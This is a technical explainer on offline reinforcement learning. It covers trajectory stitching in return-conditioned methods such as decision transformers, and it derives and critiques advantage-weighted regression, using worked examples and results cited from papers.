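- The other episodes start at the side entrance. The robot always walks to the storeroom and opens the chest.

A robot in the corridor should walk to the storeroom and open the chest. The data contain both steps, but never in the same episode. Every episode from the corridor earned 0, so the data have no example of a return of 1 from there. With a target of 0, the robot reaches the storeroom half the time, but its target is still 0, so it leaves the chest shut. More data from the same two sources wouldn't help, because neither ever produces an episode with both steps.

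Plain behaviour cloning does better. Two-thirds of all visits to the storeroom ended with an open chest, so a clone that starts in the corridor earns $\frac12 \times \frac23 = \frac13$ on average. Conditioning on a return of 0 lowers the return because it makes the robot imitate only the visits in which the chest stayed shut.

Dynamic programming solves the problem because it estimates the storeroom's value from every visit, including those from the side entrance. The storeroom is worth 1, so walking there from the corridor is also worth 1. The return label for that step is 0 because it adds up only the rewards that came later in the same episode.

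A model whose input includes earlier steps, such as a decision transformer, has an extra difficulty. Even if the user raised the target return to 1 in the storeroom, the input would still show that the robot came from the corridor, and no recorded episode with that history opened the chest.

Neural networks can generalize beyond their labels, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested the methods on a simulated point that moves around a plane with a wall. Some episodes went upwards from the start, and others went from the left side to the goal. RvS, the simple return-conditioned network, did almost as well as dynamic programming, while the decision transformer failed completely. But RvS had only copied the usual behaviour from the start, which happened to lead to places from which the data contained a path to the goal. When the researchers added episodes that went right from the start,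 RvS did no better than filtered cloning.

### When good episodes are exponentially rare

Stitching also matters when the best trajectory could occur in the data but almost never does. In another deterministic example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the first action takes the agent to one of two rooms for the rest of an $H$-step episode. In room A, a rewarding action gives a reward of 1 each time, and the behaviour policy takes it 10% of the time. In room B, a rewarding action gives 0.5, and the behaviour policy takes it half the time. After any other action, the agent gets no more reward. Room A is better because an agent that always takes the rewarding action gets twice as much reward there.

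To earn $k$ in room A, the behaviour policy must take the rewarding action $k$ times in a row, which has probability of about $0.1^k$. In room B it must do so $2k$ times, with probability of about $0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k$. For a return of 5, the probabilities are about 0.00001 in room A and 0.001 in room B. A target below $H/2$ therefore favours the worse room. Only a target above $H/2$ favours room A, and the return coverage of such a target is at most $10^{-H/2}$. Learning to choose room A therefore takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ episodes, or ten billion when $H = 20$.

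Dynamic programming only needs each transition to appear in the data. Once the data include the rewarding action in room A, which earns 1 and allows the agent to repeat it, the method can chain that step as many times as the episode allows.

The navigation experiment mentioned earlier shows a less extreme version of the problem. The goal is a region in the middle of a plane, and the data come from a random walk that drifts towards the top right. The results depended on the reward function:

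| Reward | Result of return conditioning |
|---|---|
| 1 in the goal, falling gradually with distance | Good, but not as good as dynamic programming (IQL) |
| 1 in the goal, 0 elsewhere | Poor |
| 1 in the goal, −1 in a ring around it, 0 elsewhere | Never learned to earn a positive return |

The ring is larger than the goal, so a random walk that reaches the goal usually spends more time in the ring than at the goal. Its total return is then negative, even though the walk contains a good example of how to reach the goal.

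### Changing the target while the agent acts

Some remedies change the target return during an episode, and others change the labels in the training data. The table gives the ideal results for a robot that starts in the corridor, assuming its policy observes only the current state and fits the data perfectly.

| Method | Chance of walking to the storeroom | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Return conditioning with a target of 0 | 50% | 0 |
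| Behaviour cloning | 50% | 1/3 |
| Highest recorded return from each state as the target | 50% | 1/2 |
| Labels from dynamic programming | 100% | 1 |

In *Elastic Decision Transformer*, Wu, Wang and Hamaya (2023) change the target and also shorten the model's history. For each of several history lengths, their model estimates the highest return that followed such a history in the data. In the storeroom, the estimate is 0 if the history includes the corridor and 1 if it includes only the storeroom. The program therefore drops the corridor from the input and aims for a high return. On six D4RL locomotion datasets without expert data, the method averaged 63.4, compared with 52.5 for the decision transformer and 66.7 for IQL.

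The method of Liu and colleagues conditions the policy on the highest return recorded from the current state. In large environments the same state rarely occurs twice, so a network has to estimate this return. Quantile regression can do this by estimating a high percentile of the returns from similar states, such as the 95th. If at least a fraction $c$ of visits to each state achieved the highest return, a quantile above $1 - c/2$ recovers it exactly, given enough data, a deterministic environment and no ties between actions. In a simulated maze where 10% of the episodes reached the goal, the 95th percentile was high enough for stitching but the 85th was not. When only 1% of the episodes reached the goal, stitching required the 99th percentile.

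On the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, RvS averaged 58.2 with the best of three fixed settings for the target and 66.9 with the new targets. The decision transformer improved less, from 74.7 to 76.4. On the two medium-sized AntMaze datasets, every version without a learned Q-value scored below 4 out of 100. When Liu and colleagues added a Q-value to the policy's training loss, the score on one of them rose to about 50.

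The corridor example suggests why changing the target is not enough. The robot acts correctly once it reaches the storeroom, but it still reaches it only by chance, because the first step has the same label as before. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) similarly attributes the weakness of Reinformer, another method that estimates the highest recorded return, to its lack of a Q-value.

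### Passing values back into the labels

Liu and colleagues also describe a way to change the labels, working backwards through each episode in several passes. If $\tilde g_h^k$ is the label of step $h$ after $k$ passes, then

$$\tilde g_h^k = r_h + \max\big\{f^*_{k-1}(s_{h+1}),\; \tilde g_{h+1}^k\big\}$$

where $f^*_{k-1}(s)$ is the highest label on any visit to state $s$ after the previous pass. One pass gives walking to the storeroom a label of 1, because an episode from the side entrance earned 1 from there. They prove that in a deterministic environment with unlimited data, $H-1$ passes are enough to find the best policy that uses only recorded actions.

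They distinguish this from dynamic programming because each pass uses existing labels rather than an optimal value function. The difference is small, since adding the reward to the best value available from the next state is the basic step of value iteration, a standard form of dynamic programming. The only change here is that actions missing from the data are left out. The theorem also doesn't cover stochastic environments.

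Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, had already used a similar label with a learned value function $\hat V$:

$$R_{t-1} = r_{t-1} + \max\{R_t,\; \hat V(s_t)\}$$

Q-learning Decision Transformer learns a value function $\hat V$ with CQL, replaces the recorded return with $\hat V$ wherever $\hat V$ is higher, and trains an ordinary decision transformer on the new labels. CQL keeps its estimates low, so if one is higher than the recorded return, a better continuation probably exists.

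To test stitching directly, they recorded 100 random episodes in a small grid and removed one that was close to optimal. The decision transformer scored 15.9, but it scored 42.2 with the new labels, and CQL scored 40.0. The table gives their results for three D4RL mazes with sparse rewards.

| Maze | CQL | Decision transformer | With new labels | With discounted new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
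| Small | 94.7 | 31.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 |
| Medium | 41.8 | 8.2 | 13.3 | 48.5 |
| Large | 49.6 | 2.3 | 31.0 | 62.0 |

The first version of the labels performed worse than CQL because CQL discounts later rewards, while the recorded returns were undiscounted. CQL's values were therefore often too low to replace the recorded returns. Discounting the labels as well closed the gap, but the large maze needed a different discount factor.

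*ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the return with an advantage. It learns values by dynamic programming over the recorded actions, labels each action with its estimated advantage and trains a transformer to predict actions from these labels. Another network estimates the highest advantage available in each state, and the agent uses this estimate as its target when it acts. In the corridor, walking to the storeroom has a positive advantage, so a high target favours it. The method averaged 79.6 on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 72.2 for the decision transformer and 76.9 for IQL. Advantage labels can also correct for luck, and in the puzzle game 2048 the trained agent eventually succeeded every time.

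New labels don't remove the difficulty with memory. After the agent walks in from the corridor, a transformer conditioned on a long history must still generalize, because no recorded episode with that history opened the chest. Gao and colleagues suggest combining their labels with the elastic decision transformer's variable history length.

A critic helps with stitching only if it passes values between episodes. *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trains a critic to predict the recorded return from the history and the action, without dynamic programming. It then trains the policy both to imitate the data and to choose actions whose predicted return matches or exceeds the target. In the corridor, this critic would predict 0 for walking to the storeroom, because every such episode earned 0. The method still raised the average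 on the nine locomotion datasets from 77.7 to 82.4, but this is weak evidence of stitching because more than two-thirds of the gain came from one hopper dataset.

### Stitching as generalization

Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, treat stitching as a problem of generalization. They mostly study goal-conditioned policies. In training, each state appears only with goals reached later in the same episode, but in testing the policy may have to reach a goal that the data connect to the starting state only through several episodes.

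If several policies generated the data, a single clone of all of them visits each state as often as they do on average. From a particular state, however, the clone may reach states that none of the original policies would have reached from there. For example, the clone in the corridor sometimes opens the chest, although this never happened in a recorded episode from the corridor. Standard guarantees for supervised learning don't cover such cases because they assume that the training and test examples come from the same distribution.

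Ghugare and colleagues found that D4RL's maze datasets contain most of the state-goal pairs used in testing, so a good score there doesn't necessarily require stitching. They built new datasets in which each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region of a maze, then tested methods on routes between regions. RvS and the decision transformer both struggled. Ten times as much data hardly helped the decision transformer, and adding layers had no effect.

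They fix this by creating new training examples. Suppose an action led to a goal $g$ later in its episode. The program looks for another episode that passed close to $g$ and replaces $g$ with a state that episode reached afterwards. The action is still a sensible first step because it leads to where the two episodes meet. In the corridor example, walking to the storeroom becomes an example of how to open the chest. This improved both methods on five of six maze tasks. It also helped on most of the tasks with images, including one where each recorded policy collected one key and the agent had to collect two.

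Data augmentation only partly solves this problem. Each replacement joins only two episodes, and the program needs a reliable measure of distance, since two points can be close together but on opposite sides of a wall. The method also doesn't compare the routes it creates, so it can teach a roundabout route as readily as the shortest one.

### Is it still supervised learning?

The elastic decision transformer, Liu and colleagues' changing targets, and data augmentation still count as plain supervised learning because every network learns from recorded data and none has to predict its own changing estimates. These methods can join some trajectories, but they don't generally identify which first step leads to the best combination.

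The Q-learning decision transformer and ACT combine good parts of different trajectories, but only the policy in each method learns by ordinary supervised learning. The labels come from a value function that learns partly from its own estimates, which brings back some of the problems that return conditioning was meant to avoid. When Yamagata and colleagues moved all rewards to the end of the episode, CQL overestimated most values in the walker's training-history dataset. Relabeling the data with these values lowered the decision transformer's score from 51.6 to 29.6. In a similar test by Gao and colleagues, the average scores across four datasets were 88.0 for the ordinary decision transformer, 81.7 for ACT and 62.7 for IQL.

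In the critic-guided decision transformer, by contrast, the critic learns from recorded returns by supervised learning, but the policy does more than imitate. Part of the policy's loss favors any action to which the critic assigns a high value, even one that never occurred in the data. Wang and colleagues keep the imitation term because the critic may overestimate the value of such actions.

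## How does advantage-weighted regression work?

Advantage-weighted regression also uses a critic, but its policy only imitates recorded actions, each weighted by $\exp(A/\beta)$, where the constant $\beta$ is the temperature. The exponential comes from maximizing the policy's improvement while keeping it close to the behaviour policy.

### Where the exponential comes from

Let $\mu$ be the behaviour policy and $\pi$ the new one. Peng and colleagues start from a known formula for the difference between their expected returns:

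$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^\mu(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The new policy chooses the actions, but the advantages are those under the old policy. Each advantage is the expected value of $r_t + \gamma V^\mu(s_{t+1}) - V^\mu(s_t)$. When the discounted advantages are summed over an episode, the intermediate values cancel, which leaves the expected return minus the value of the starting state. For example, the corridor robot's behaviour policy earns 4 on average. Walking on has an advantage of 2 and opening the chest has an advantage of 4, so a policy that always does both earns $4 + 2 + 4 = 10$.

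Maximizing this sum is difficult because the new policy changes which states the agent visits. Peng and colleagues therefore use the states that $\mu$ visits. For the robot this gives an improvement of $2 + \frac12 \times 4 = 4$ instead of 6, because the behaviour policy reaches the storeroom only half the time. The approximation is accurate only if the two policies are similar, so they limit the KL divergence between them:

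$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) A(s,a)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\mu(\cdot \mid s))\big] \le \epsilon$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\beta$ turns the limit into a price for moving away from $\mu$. In each state, the problem is then to maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) A(s,a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}$$

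with probabilities that sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(a \mid s)$ to zero gives $\log \pi = \log \mu + A/\beta + \text{constant}$, or

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\mu(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the advantages are exact, $\pi^*$ is at least as good as $\mu$. Keeping $\mu$ would score 0 in the per-state problem, so the solution scores at least 0, and its average advantage in every state cannot be negative.

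The last step is to fit a network $\pi_\theta$ to this ideal policy. Minimizing the KL divergence from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_\theta$ is the same as minimizing

$$-\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\Big[\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,\frac{\exp(A(s,a)/\beta)}{Z(s)}\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\Big]$$

Because $\mu$ appears inside the sum, we can estimate the sum by averaging over recorded actions. The factor $1/Z(s)$ only affects how much each state counts, and Peng and colleagues leave it out. The result is the behaviour cloning loss with each example weighted by $\exp(A/\beta)$.

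### Choosing the temperature

Suppose a state has three equally likely actions with advantages of 1, 0 and −1. With $\beta = 1$ their weights are 2.72, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 4.09, so the best action gets a probability of $2.72/4.09 \approx 0.67$. The table shows how the ideal policy changes with the temperature.

| Temperature $\beta$ | Advantage 1 | Advantage 0 | Advantage −1 | Average advantage | KL divergence from $\mu$ |
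|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Near zero | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.10 |

A very high temperature gives plain cloning, while near zero the policy takes only the best recorded action in each state.

A low temperature is risky when the advantages are only estimates. If the critic overestimates an advantage by 1, the weight is 2.7 times too large with $\beta = 1$ and 7.4 times too large with $\beta = 0.5$. A few examples can also dominate training, since one with a weight of $e^{10}$ counts almost 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of $e^2$. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) reports severe overfitting on a small maze dataset with a temperature of about 0.33.

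### The algorithm

Peng and colleagues designed the method for an agent that keeps collecting data. It starts with a random policy and repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for about 2,000 steps and add the results to a replay buffer, which holds the latest 50,000 steps.
2. Fit the value function to the returns-to-go in the buffer by minimizing $\mathbb{E}\big[(R_t - V(s_t))^2\big]$.
3. Fit the policy to the actions in the buffer by minimizing $-\mathbb{E}\big[w_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$, with the weight $w_t = \min\big(\exp((R_t - V(s_t))/\beta),\, 20\big)$.

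Steps 2 and 3 are ordinary regressions, although the standard version replaces $R_t$ with a less noisy mixture of recorded rewards and estimates from the previous value function. Plain returns also work, but the results are somewhat worse.

The cap of 20 on the weights stops rare, very large values from destabilizing training. It has a strong effect because Peng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 in every experiment. The weight then reaches 20 at an advantage of only 0.15, and all actions with larger advantages get the same weight. In the three-action example, the capped weights give the best action a probability of 95% and the middle one 5%. Without the cap, the best action would get almost 100%. Since $\beta$ is fixed, the algorithm doesn't enforce any particular limit $\epsilon$ on the KL divergence.

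The buffer contains actions from many past policies, so $\mu$ is a mixture of those policies. Peng and colleagues show that the derivation still works if the baseline is the average of the policies' values, weighted by how often each policy visits the state. Fitting one value function to the whole buffer estimates this average. The new policy has to stay near $\mu$, which changes more slowly when the buffer is larger. In tests with buffers of 5,000 to 500,000 steps, small buffers could make training unstable, while large ones made it steadier but slower.

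The derivation requires the average return of an action, but the algorithm uses the return from a single episode. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the weights. Because the weight is exponential in the return, a lucky return raises it more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. The same problem occurs in control as inference.

### The 2019 experiments

The main tests were standard simulations in which the agent controls a walking body or lands a spacecraft. The table gives final returns, averaged over five runs. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy-gradient method, and soft actor-critic (SAC) learns a Q-function from stored data.

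| Task | PPO | SAC | Reward-weighted regression | Advantage-weighted regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,161 | 5,909 | 181 | 5,067 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,920 | 9,297 | 1,400 | 9,136 |
| Hopper | 1,391 | 2,769 | 605 | 3,405 |
| Humanoid | 695 | 8,048 | 509 | 4,996 |
| LunarLander | 121 | – | 185 | 229 |
| Walker2d | 2,617 | 5,805 | 406 | 5,813 |

Advantage-weighted regression beat PPO on every task. It came close to SAC or beat it on three of the five tasks where both were tested, but needed more experience than SAC to do so. Its performance fell the most when the replay buffer or the value baseline was removed.

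Peng and colleagues also trained simulated characters to copy motion-capture recordings. On a scale from 0 to 1, a humanoid learning a cartwheel scored 0.78 with advantage-weighted regression, compared with 0.76 with a carefully tuned PPO and 0.03 with reward-weighted regression. In offline tests, each with a million recorded steps, advantage-weighted regression matched or outperformed the policy that generated the data. It needed no modification, because the recorded data took the place of the replay buffer.

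### Relatives of the method

The related methods all train a policy by imitation, but they differ in how they weight actions and in where those actions come from.

| Method | How it differs from advantage-weighted regression |
|---|---|
| Reward-weighted regression (2007) | Weights by the return, without subtracting a baseline, and usually trains only on the latest policy's data |
| Maximum a posteriori policy optimization, MPO (2018) | Learns a Q-function for the current policy and adjusts the temperature during training |
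| Advantage-weighted actor-critic, AWAC (2020) | Replaces recorded returns with a learned Q-function |
| Critic-regularized regression, CRR (2020) | Uses a learned Q-function, and can discard actions with negative advantages instead of weighting them |
| Implicit Q-learning, IQL (2021) | Estimates the value of the better recorded actions, then uses the same weighted loss for the policy |
| Q-value weighted regression (2021) | Scores several possible actions in each state instead of only the recorded one |

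Subtracting a baseline divides every weight in a state by the same number, which leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged but changes how much each state counts. With $\beta = 1$ and no baseline, an average action in a state worth 10 would count about 22,000 times as much as an average action in a state worth 0. The network would then learn mostly from states where every action does well.

IQL changes the critic by training its value function with an *expectile* loss, which penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. Suppose half the recorded actions in a state are worth 10 and the other half 0. An ordinary squared error gives a value of 5, but counting underestimates nine times as much gives 9. IQL can therefore approximate the value of the best recorded action from the data alone.

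*Q-Value Weighted Regression* (Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) addresses a weakness in the policy loss that appears when no state in the data occurs with two different actions. This is typical of robots with cameras, since even a little noise makes every image unique. The loss in each state is then a single term, $-w \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which is minimized for any positive weight $w$ by taking the recorded action with probability 1. Advantage-weighted regression therefore reduces to plain cloning.

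To test this, Kozakowski and colleagues built a game with $N$ bits. The agent flips one bit at each of five steps, earning 1 for changing a 0 to a 1 and losing 1 for the reverse. Advantage-weighted regression started to deteriorate at $N = 8$, and with 20 to 30 bits it struggled to gain even one point. Q-value weighted regression still did well at $N = 30$, which gives about five billion states. For each state, it samples several actions from the policy that collected the data and estimates their advantages with a Q-function, so it can weight the actions against one another.

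The theorem assumes that the network can fit every state separately. Real networks usually give similar outputs for similar states, which is presumably why the original method worked on walking tasks, where exact states rarely repeat.

### How it compares with other ways of using a critic

Weighted regression is one of several ways to turn a critic's learned values into a policy. Another is to adjust the policy's actions in the direction that raises the critic's value estimate, with a behavior cloning term to keep them near the data. A third is to sample several actions from a policy trained only by behavior cloning and take the one with the highest estimated value.

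Park and colleagues compared these three options in 2024, using the same critics and tuning each option separately. Following the critic's gradient matched or outperformed weighted regression in 15 of 16 settings. The table gives some of their average scores with an IQL critic.

| Task | Weighted regression | Critic's gradient plus cloning | Best of several clones' actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
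| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Kitchen tasks | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Large maze | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Hopper | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Robot arm with images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

They give three likely reasons. Weighted regression learns mainly from a few examples with high weights. With an expressive network and limited data, it can also memorize every recorded action, as in Kozakowski and colleagues' theorem. Finally, it can only reproduce or blend recorded actions, whereas the gradient can lead to better actions just outside the data. This restriction helps when the critic is unreliable outside the data, but it seems to have hurt performance on the walker's exploratory data.

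More recent policies can represent several distinct good actions in a state, but weighted regression still scores lower than other training methods. *Flow Q-Learning* (Park, Li and Levine, 2025) used flow policies, which turn random noise into an action through a series of small steps. On 50 simulated tasks, weighted regression averaged about 16 out of 100, compared with 29 for passing the critic's gradient back through all the steps and 44 for training a simpler one-step policy with the critic. The three versions shared the same code, but each policy also influenced what its critic learned, so the policy loss may not explain the whole gap.

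Zhou and Levine removed this complication in 2026 by giving every method the same IQL critic. On 26 tasks with sparse rewards, both weighting by advantage and keeping only positive-advantage actions did poorly compared with a strong actor-critic method. Their own method did best, although it aims for the same ideal policy, $\mu \exp(A/\beta)$. It trains a flow policy that takes the advantage as an input. At each step from noise to action, it starts from the direction a plain clone would take and adds $w$ times the difference between the directions for a high advantage $y_+$ and a low one $y_-$. If the training labels are advantages with added noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the resulting temperature is

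$$\beta = \frac{\sigma^2}{w\,(y_+ - y_-)}$$

Weighted regression therefore seems to do poorly because of how it fits the ideal policy, not because of the exponential formula. Zhou and Levine also train on extra actions that they sample from a clone and score with the critic, so there are several actions to compare in each state.

Weighted regression has a similar disadvantage when the agent keeps collecting data. In *OGPO*, Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned simulated robots with different policy losses, keeping the critic, the stored data and the advantages the same. Weighted regression was brittle on precise or long tasks. It could imitate actions with high estimated values, but it did not reliably suppress bad ones when the critic was imperfect. Its weights are always positive, so a bad action becomes less likely only if better actions displace it. The PPO-style loss that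 Patil and colleagues prefer lowers a bad action's probability directly.

The claim that weighted regression stays close to the data needs qualifying. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) marked out a region intended to contain 95% of a plain clone's actions. About 31% of a weighted policy's actions fell outside it, compared with 7% of the clone's and 17% for a policy that followed the critic's gradient. They interpret this as drift towards actions that the critic overestimates. However, rare actions in the data can also lie outside the region, and weighting can make them common. If an action makes up 5% of the data and has a weight of 20, while all others have a weight of 1, the ideal policy takes it about half the time.

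Their alternative leaves the clone unchanged and uses the critic to select among the actions the clone proposes. Across 30 tasks, the success rate was 68.5%, compared with 47.9% for a policy trained alongside an IQL critic. On a task with two cubes, the success rate rose from 5% with one proposed action to 77% with four, then fell to 62% with 32, probably because a larger set is more likely to include an action whose value the critic badly overestimates.

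Researchers still use exponential weights, often as one part of a larger method. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) uses them to train policies that balance several objectives, using data from agents that each pursued a single objective. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces each recorded action with a better one nearby before applying the weights. In *Guided Flow Policy* (2025), exponential weights did slightly better than the paper's own weighting on standard tasks but worse on harder ones.

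*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) uses weighted regression because this method doesn't require the critic to evaluate actions unlike those in its training data. The critic learns only state values, so the paper estimates an action's advantage as $V(s') - V(s)$, the change in value from one state to the next. This estimate is biased in a stochastic environment because it attributes the effects of chance in the transition to the action.

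## Where does long-horizon credit assignment take place when the loss is weighted regression?

In weighted regression, credit assignment takes place in the critic, or in whatever else supplies the advantages. The policy's loss for one recorded step is

$$-w_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad w_t = \exp(A_t/\beta)$$

The next state and the later rewards don't appear in the policy's regression loss, so they can affect the policy only through the weight $w_t$. If someone calculated all the weights, then deleted the rewards and shuffled the steps of every episode together, the policy could still learn exactly the same thing. The critic could not learn from such data, because its training depends on what followed each action.

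Implicit Q-learning (IQL) separates value learning from policy training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, note that the policy has no influence on the value function and can therefore be trained after the critic is finished.

### Stopping now or continuing

Suppose a robot can stop now for a reward of 1 or continue for no immediate reward. If it continues, it chooses between two doors at the next step. The correct door leads to a chest, which gives a reward of 10 one step later, and the other door gives nothing. The behaviour policy stops half the time.

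Suppose first that the behaviour policy always chooses the right door. Continuing is then worth $10\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and stopping is worth 1. Weighted regression favours continuing if

$$10\gamma^2 > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad \gamma > \sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$$

With a temperature of $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy continues 35% of the time if $\gamma = 0.2$ and 82% of the time if $\gamma = 0.5$. The policy's loss function is the same in both cases, and only the critic's outputs differ.

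Discounts used in practice are much closer to 1, but they still matter in long tasks. Patil and colleagues use 0.99 for a robot task of 400 steps and 0.999 for tasks of 800 to 1,000 steps. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps 37% of its value with a discount of 0.999 and about 0.004% with a discount of 0.99.

Now suppose there is no discount and the behaviour policy chooses the right door only 5% of the time. Continuing is worth $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$ under this policy, so the state's value is 0.75. The advantage is +0.25 for stopping and −0.25 for continuing. One round of weighting with $\beta = 1$ therefore raises the probability of stopping from 50% to 62%, even though the best plan is to continue and choose the right door, which gives a return of 10.

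The same round also fixes the later mistake. The right door has an advantage of 9.5 and the wrong one −0.5, so the new policy chooses the right door 99.9% of the time. Its average return is about 4.4, compared with 0.75 for the behaviour policy. With a temperature near zero, the new policy would always stop and earn only 1.

A second round would use the values of the *new* policy, under which continuing is worth almost 10, so the weights would overwhelmingly favour it. One round of weighting with exact advantages improves on the behaviour policy, but reaching the best policy generally takes more rounds, or a critic that estimates the value of the best continuation instead of the behaviour policy's.

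Return conditioning finds the best plan at once. Every recorded episode that earned 10 began by continuing and then took the right door, so a policy conditioned on a return of 10 does both. Only one episode in 40 earned 10, but this rarity doesn't matter in a deterministic environment with enough data.

Suppose instead that there is only one door, and the chest behind it is full 5% of the time by chance. The same share of episodes that continue earn 10, but continuing is now worth only 0.5 even if the agent chooses well. A policy with a target of 10 would still continue, while weighting by average returns would correctly favour stopping. A good critic therefore has to estimate the return averaged over chance, given good choices by the agent.

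### Which future the critic evaluates

A critic that simply fits the observed returns avoids errors that build up from one estimate to the next, but its targets are noisy. An $n$-step return uses only the next $n$ rewards and an estimate of the rest:

$$G_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

TD($\lambda$) (temporal difference) averages these returns over all $n$, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ for each extra step. With $\lambda = 1$ it reduces to the observed return, and with $\lambda = 0$ it uses one reward and one estimate. Peng and colleagues used TD($\lambda$) in the standard version of advantage-weighted regression.

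Later methods mostly learn a Q-function by bootstrapping, which means that the target for $Q(s,a)$, $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$, uses the current estimate of $Q$. According to *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025), this makes better use of data from other policies, so the agent needs fewer samples. The critic evaluates the behaviour policy if $a'$ is the next recorded action, as in SARSA, and the current policy if $a'$ comes from that policy.

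Observed returns, TD($\lambda$) and SARSA differ in noise and in error, but with unlimited data from one behaviour policy they all give continuing a value of 0.5. To do better, a critic must give extra weight to good later actions. Kozakowski and colleagues sample several actions from the data-collecting policy and put their average, their maximum or a compromise between the two into the target. IQL uses an expectile of the recorded actions' values. At the two doors, 5% of those values are 10 and the rest are 0, so the expectile $m$ solves

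$$\tau \times 0.05 \times (10 - m) = (1-\tau) \times 0.95 \times m$$

where a larger $\tau$ penalizes underestimates more. The table shows the value that each critic gives to continuing, assuming it learns perfectly.

| Critic | Value of continuing |
|---|---|
| Observed returns, TD($\lambda$) or SARSA | 0.5 |
| IQL with $\tau = 0.7$ | 1.1 |
| IQL with $\tau = 0.9$ | 3.2 |
| Maximum of eight sampled actions | 3.4 on average |
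| IQL with $\tau = 0.99$ | 8.4 |
| Maximum over all recorded actions | 10 |

Stopping is worth 1, so even $\tau = 0.7$ barely tips the weights towards continuing. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that IQL's values approach those of the best recorded actions as $\tau$ approaches 1, but they add that a larger $\tau$ makes the values harder to learn. They used 0.7 for locomotion and 0.9 for AntMaze.

Any gap between the expectile and the maximum compounds over time. Suppose the robot must choose correctly at several pairs of doors in a row, and the behaviour policy chooses correctly 5% of the time at each pair. With $\tau = 0.9$, each pair multiplies the value by about 0.32. Continuing is worth 1.03 with two pairs and 0.33 with three, so the policy would again learn to stop.

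### How luck gets back in

The calculations above use an *average* return in the exponent, but the original algorithm can use the return of a single episode, which gives too much weight to actions whose returns are sometimes high by chance.

Suppose an agent chooses between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that yields +3 or −3 with equal probability. The behaviour policy takes each option half the time, and $\beta = 1$. We omit the baseline because subtracting it doesn't affect the comparison.

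| Weights | Gamble | Sure reward | Gamble's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From single returns | $\frac12(e^3 + e^{-3}) \approx 10.07$ | $e^1 \approx 2.72$ | 79% |
| From expected returns | $e^0 = 1$ | $e^1 \approx 2.72$ | 27% |

More data would only make the 79% more exact. The gamble counts as much as a sure reward of $\log 10.07 \approx 2.31$, even though it averages 0. For moderate amounts of risk, this distortion is roughly

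$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{R/\beta}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\text{Var}(R)}{2\beta}$$

so variance acts as a bonus, and a lower temperature makes the bonus larger. In this example, single returns favour the gamble at any temperature below about 4.2. A cap on the weights reduces the effect. With Peng and colleagues' temperature of 0.05 and cap of 20, a win and a sure reward both reach the cap, so the gamble gets only a third of the weight.

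Researchers in risk-sensitive control have studied the same exponential as an objective. *Particle Value Functions* (2017) suggests that risk-seeking may help in deterministic environments, where an agent can exactly repeat a good trajectory, but that it needn't raise the expected return. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) finds that emphasizing the highest returns can sometimes speed up learning of policies with a high average return. The two-door example shows how this might happen. Uncapped weights from single returns make the robot continue 99.8% of the time after the first round, because the rare returns of 10 dominate. Continuing is right if the 10 depends on the robot's choice of door, but the weights would have the same effect if the chest were full only by chance.

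The problem comes from the exponential rather than from weighting by returns. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) analyses weights proportional to the return, and shows that each action's total weight is then proportional to its expected return. If we add 4 to every return to keep the weights positive, the gamble then averages 4 and the sure reward becomes 5, so the gamble gets 44% of the total weight.

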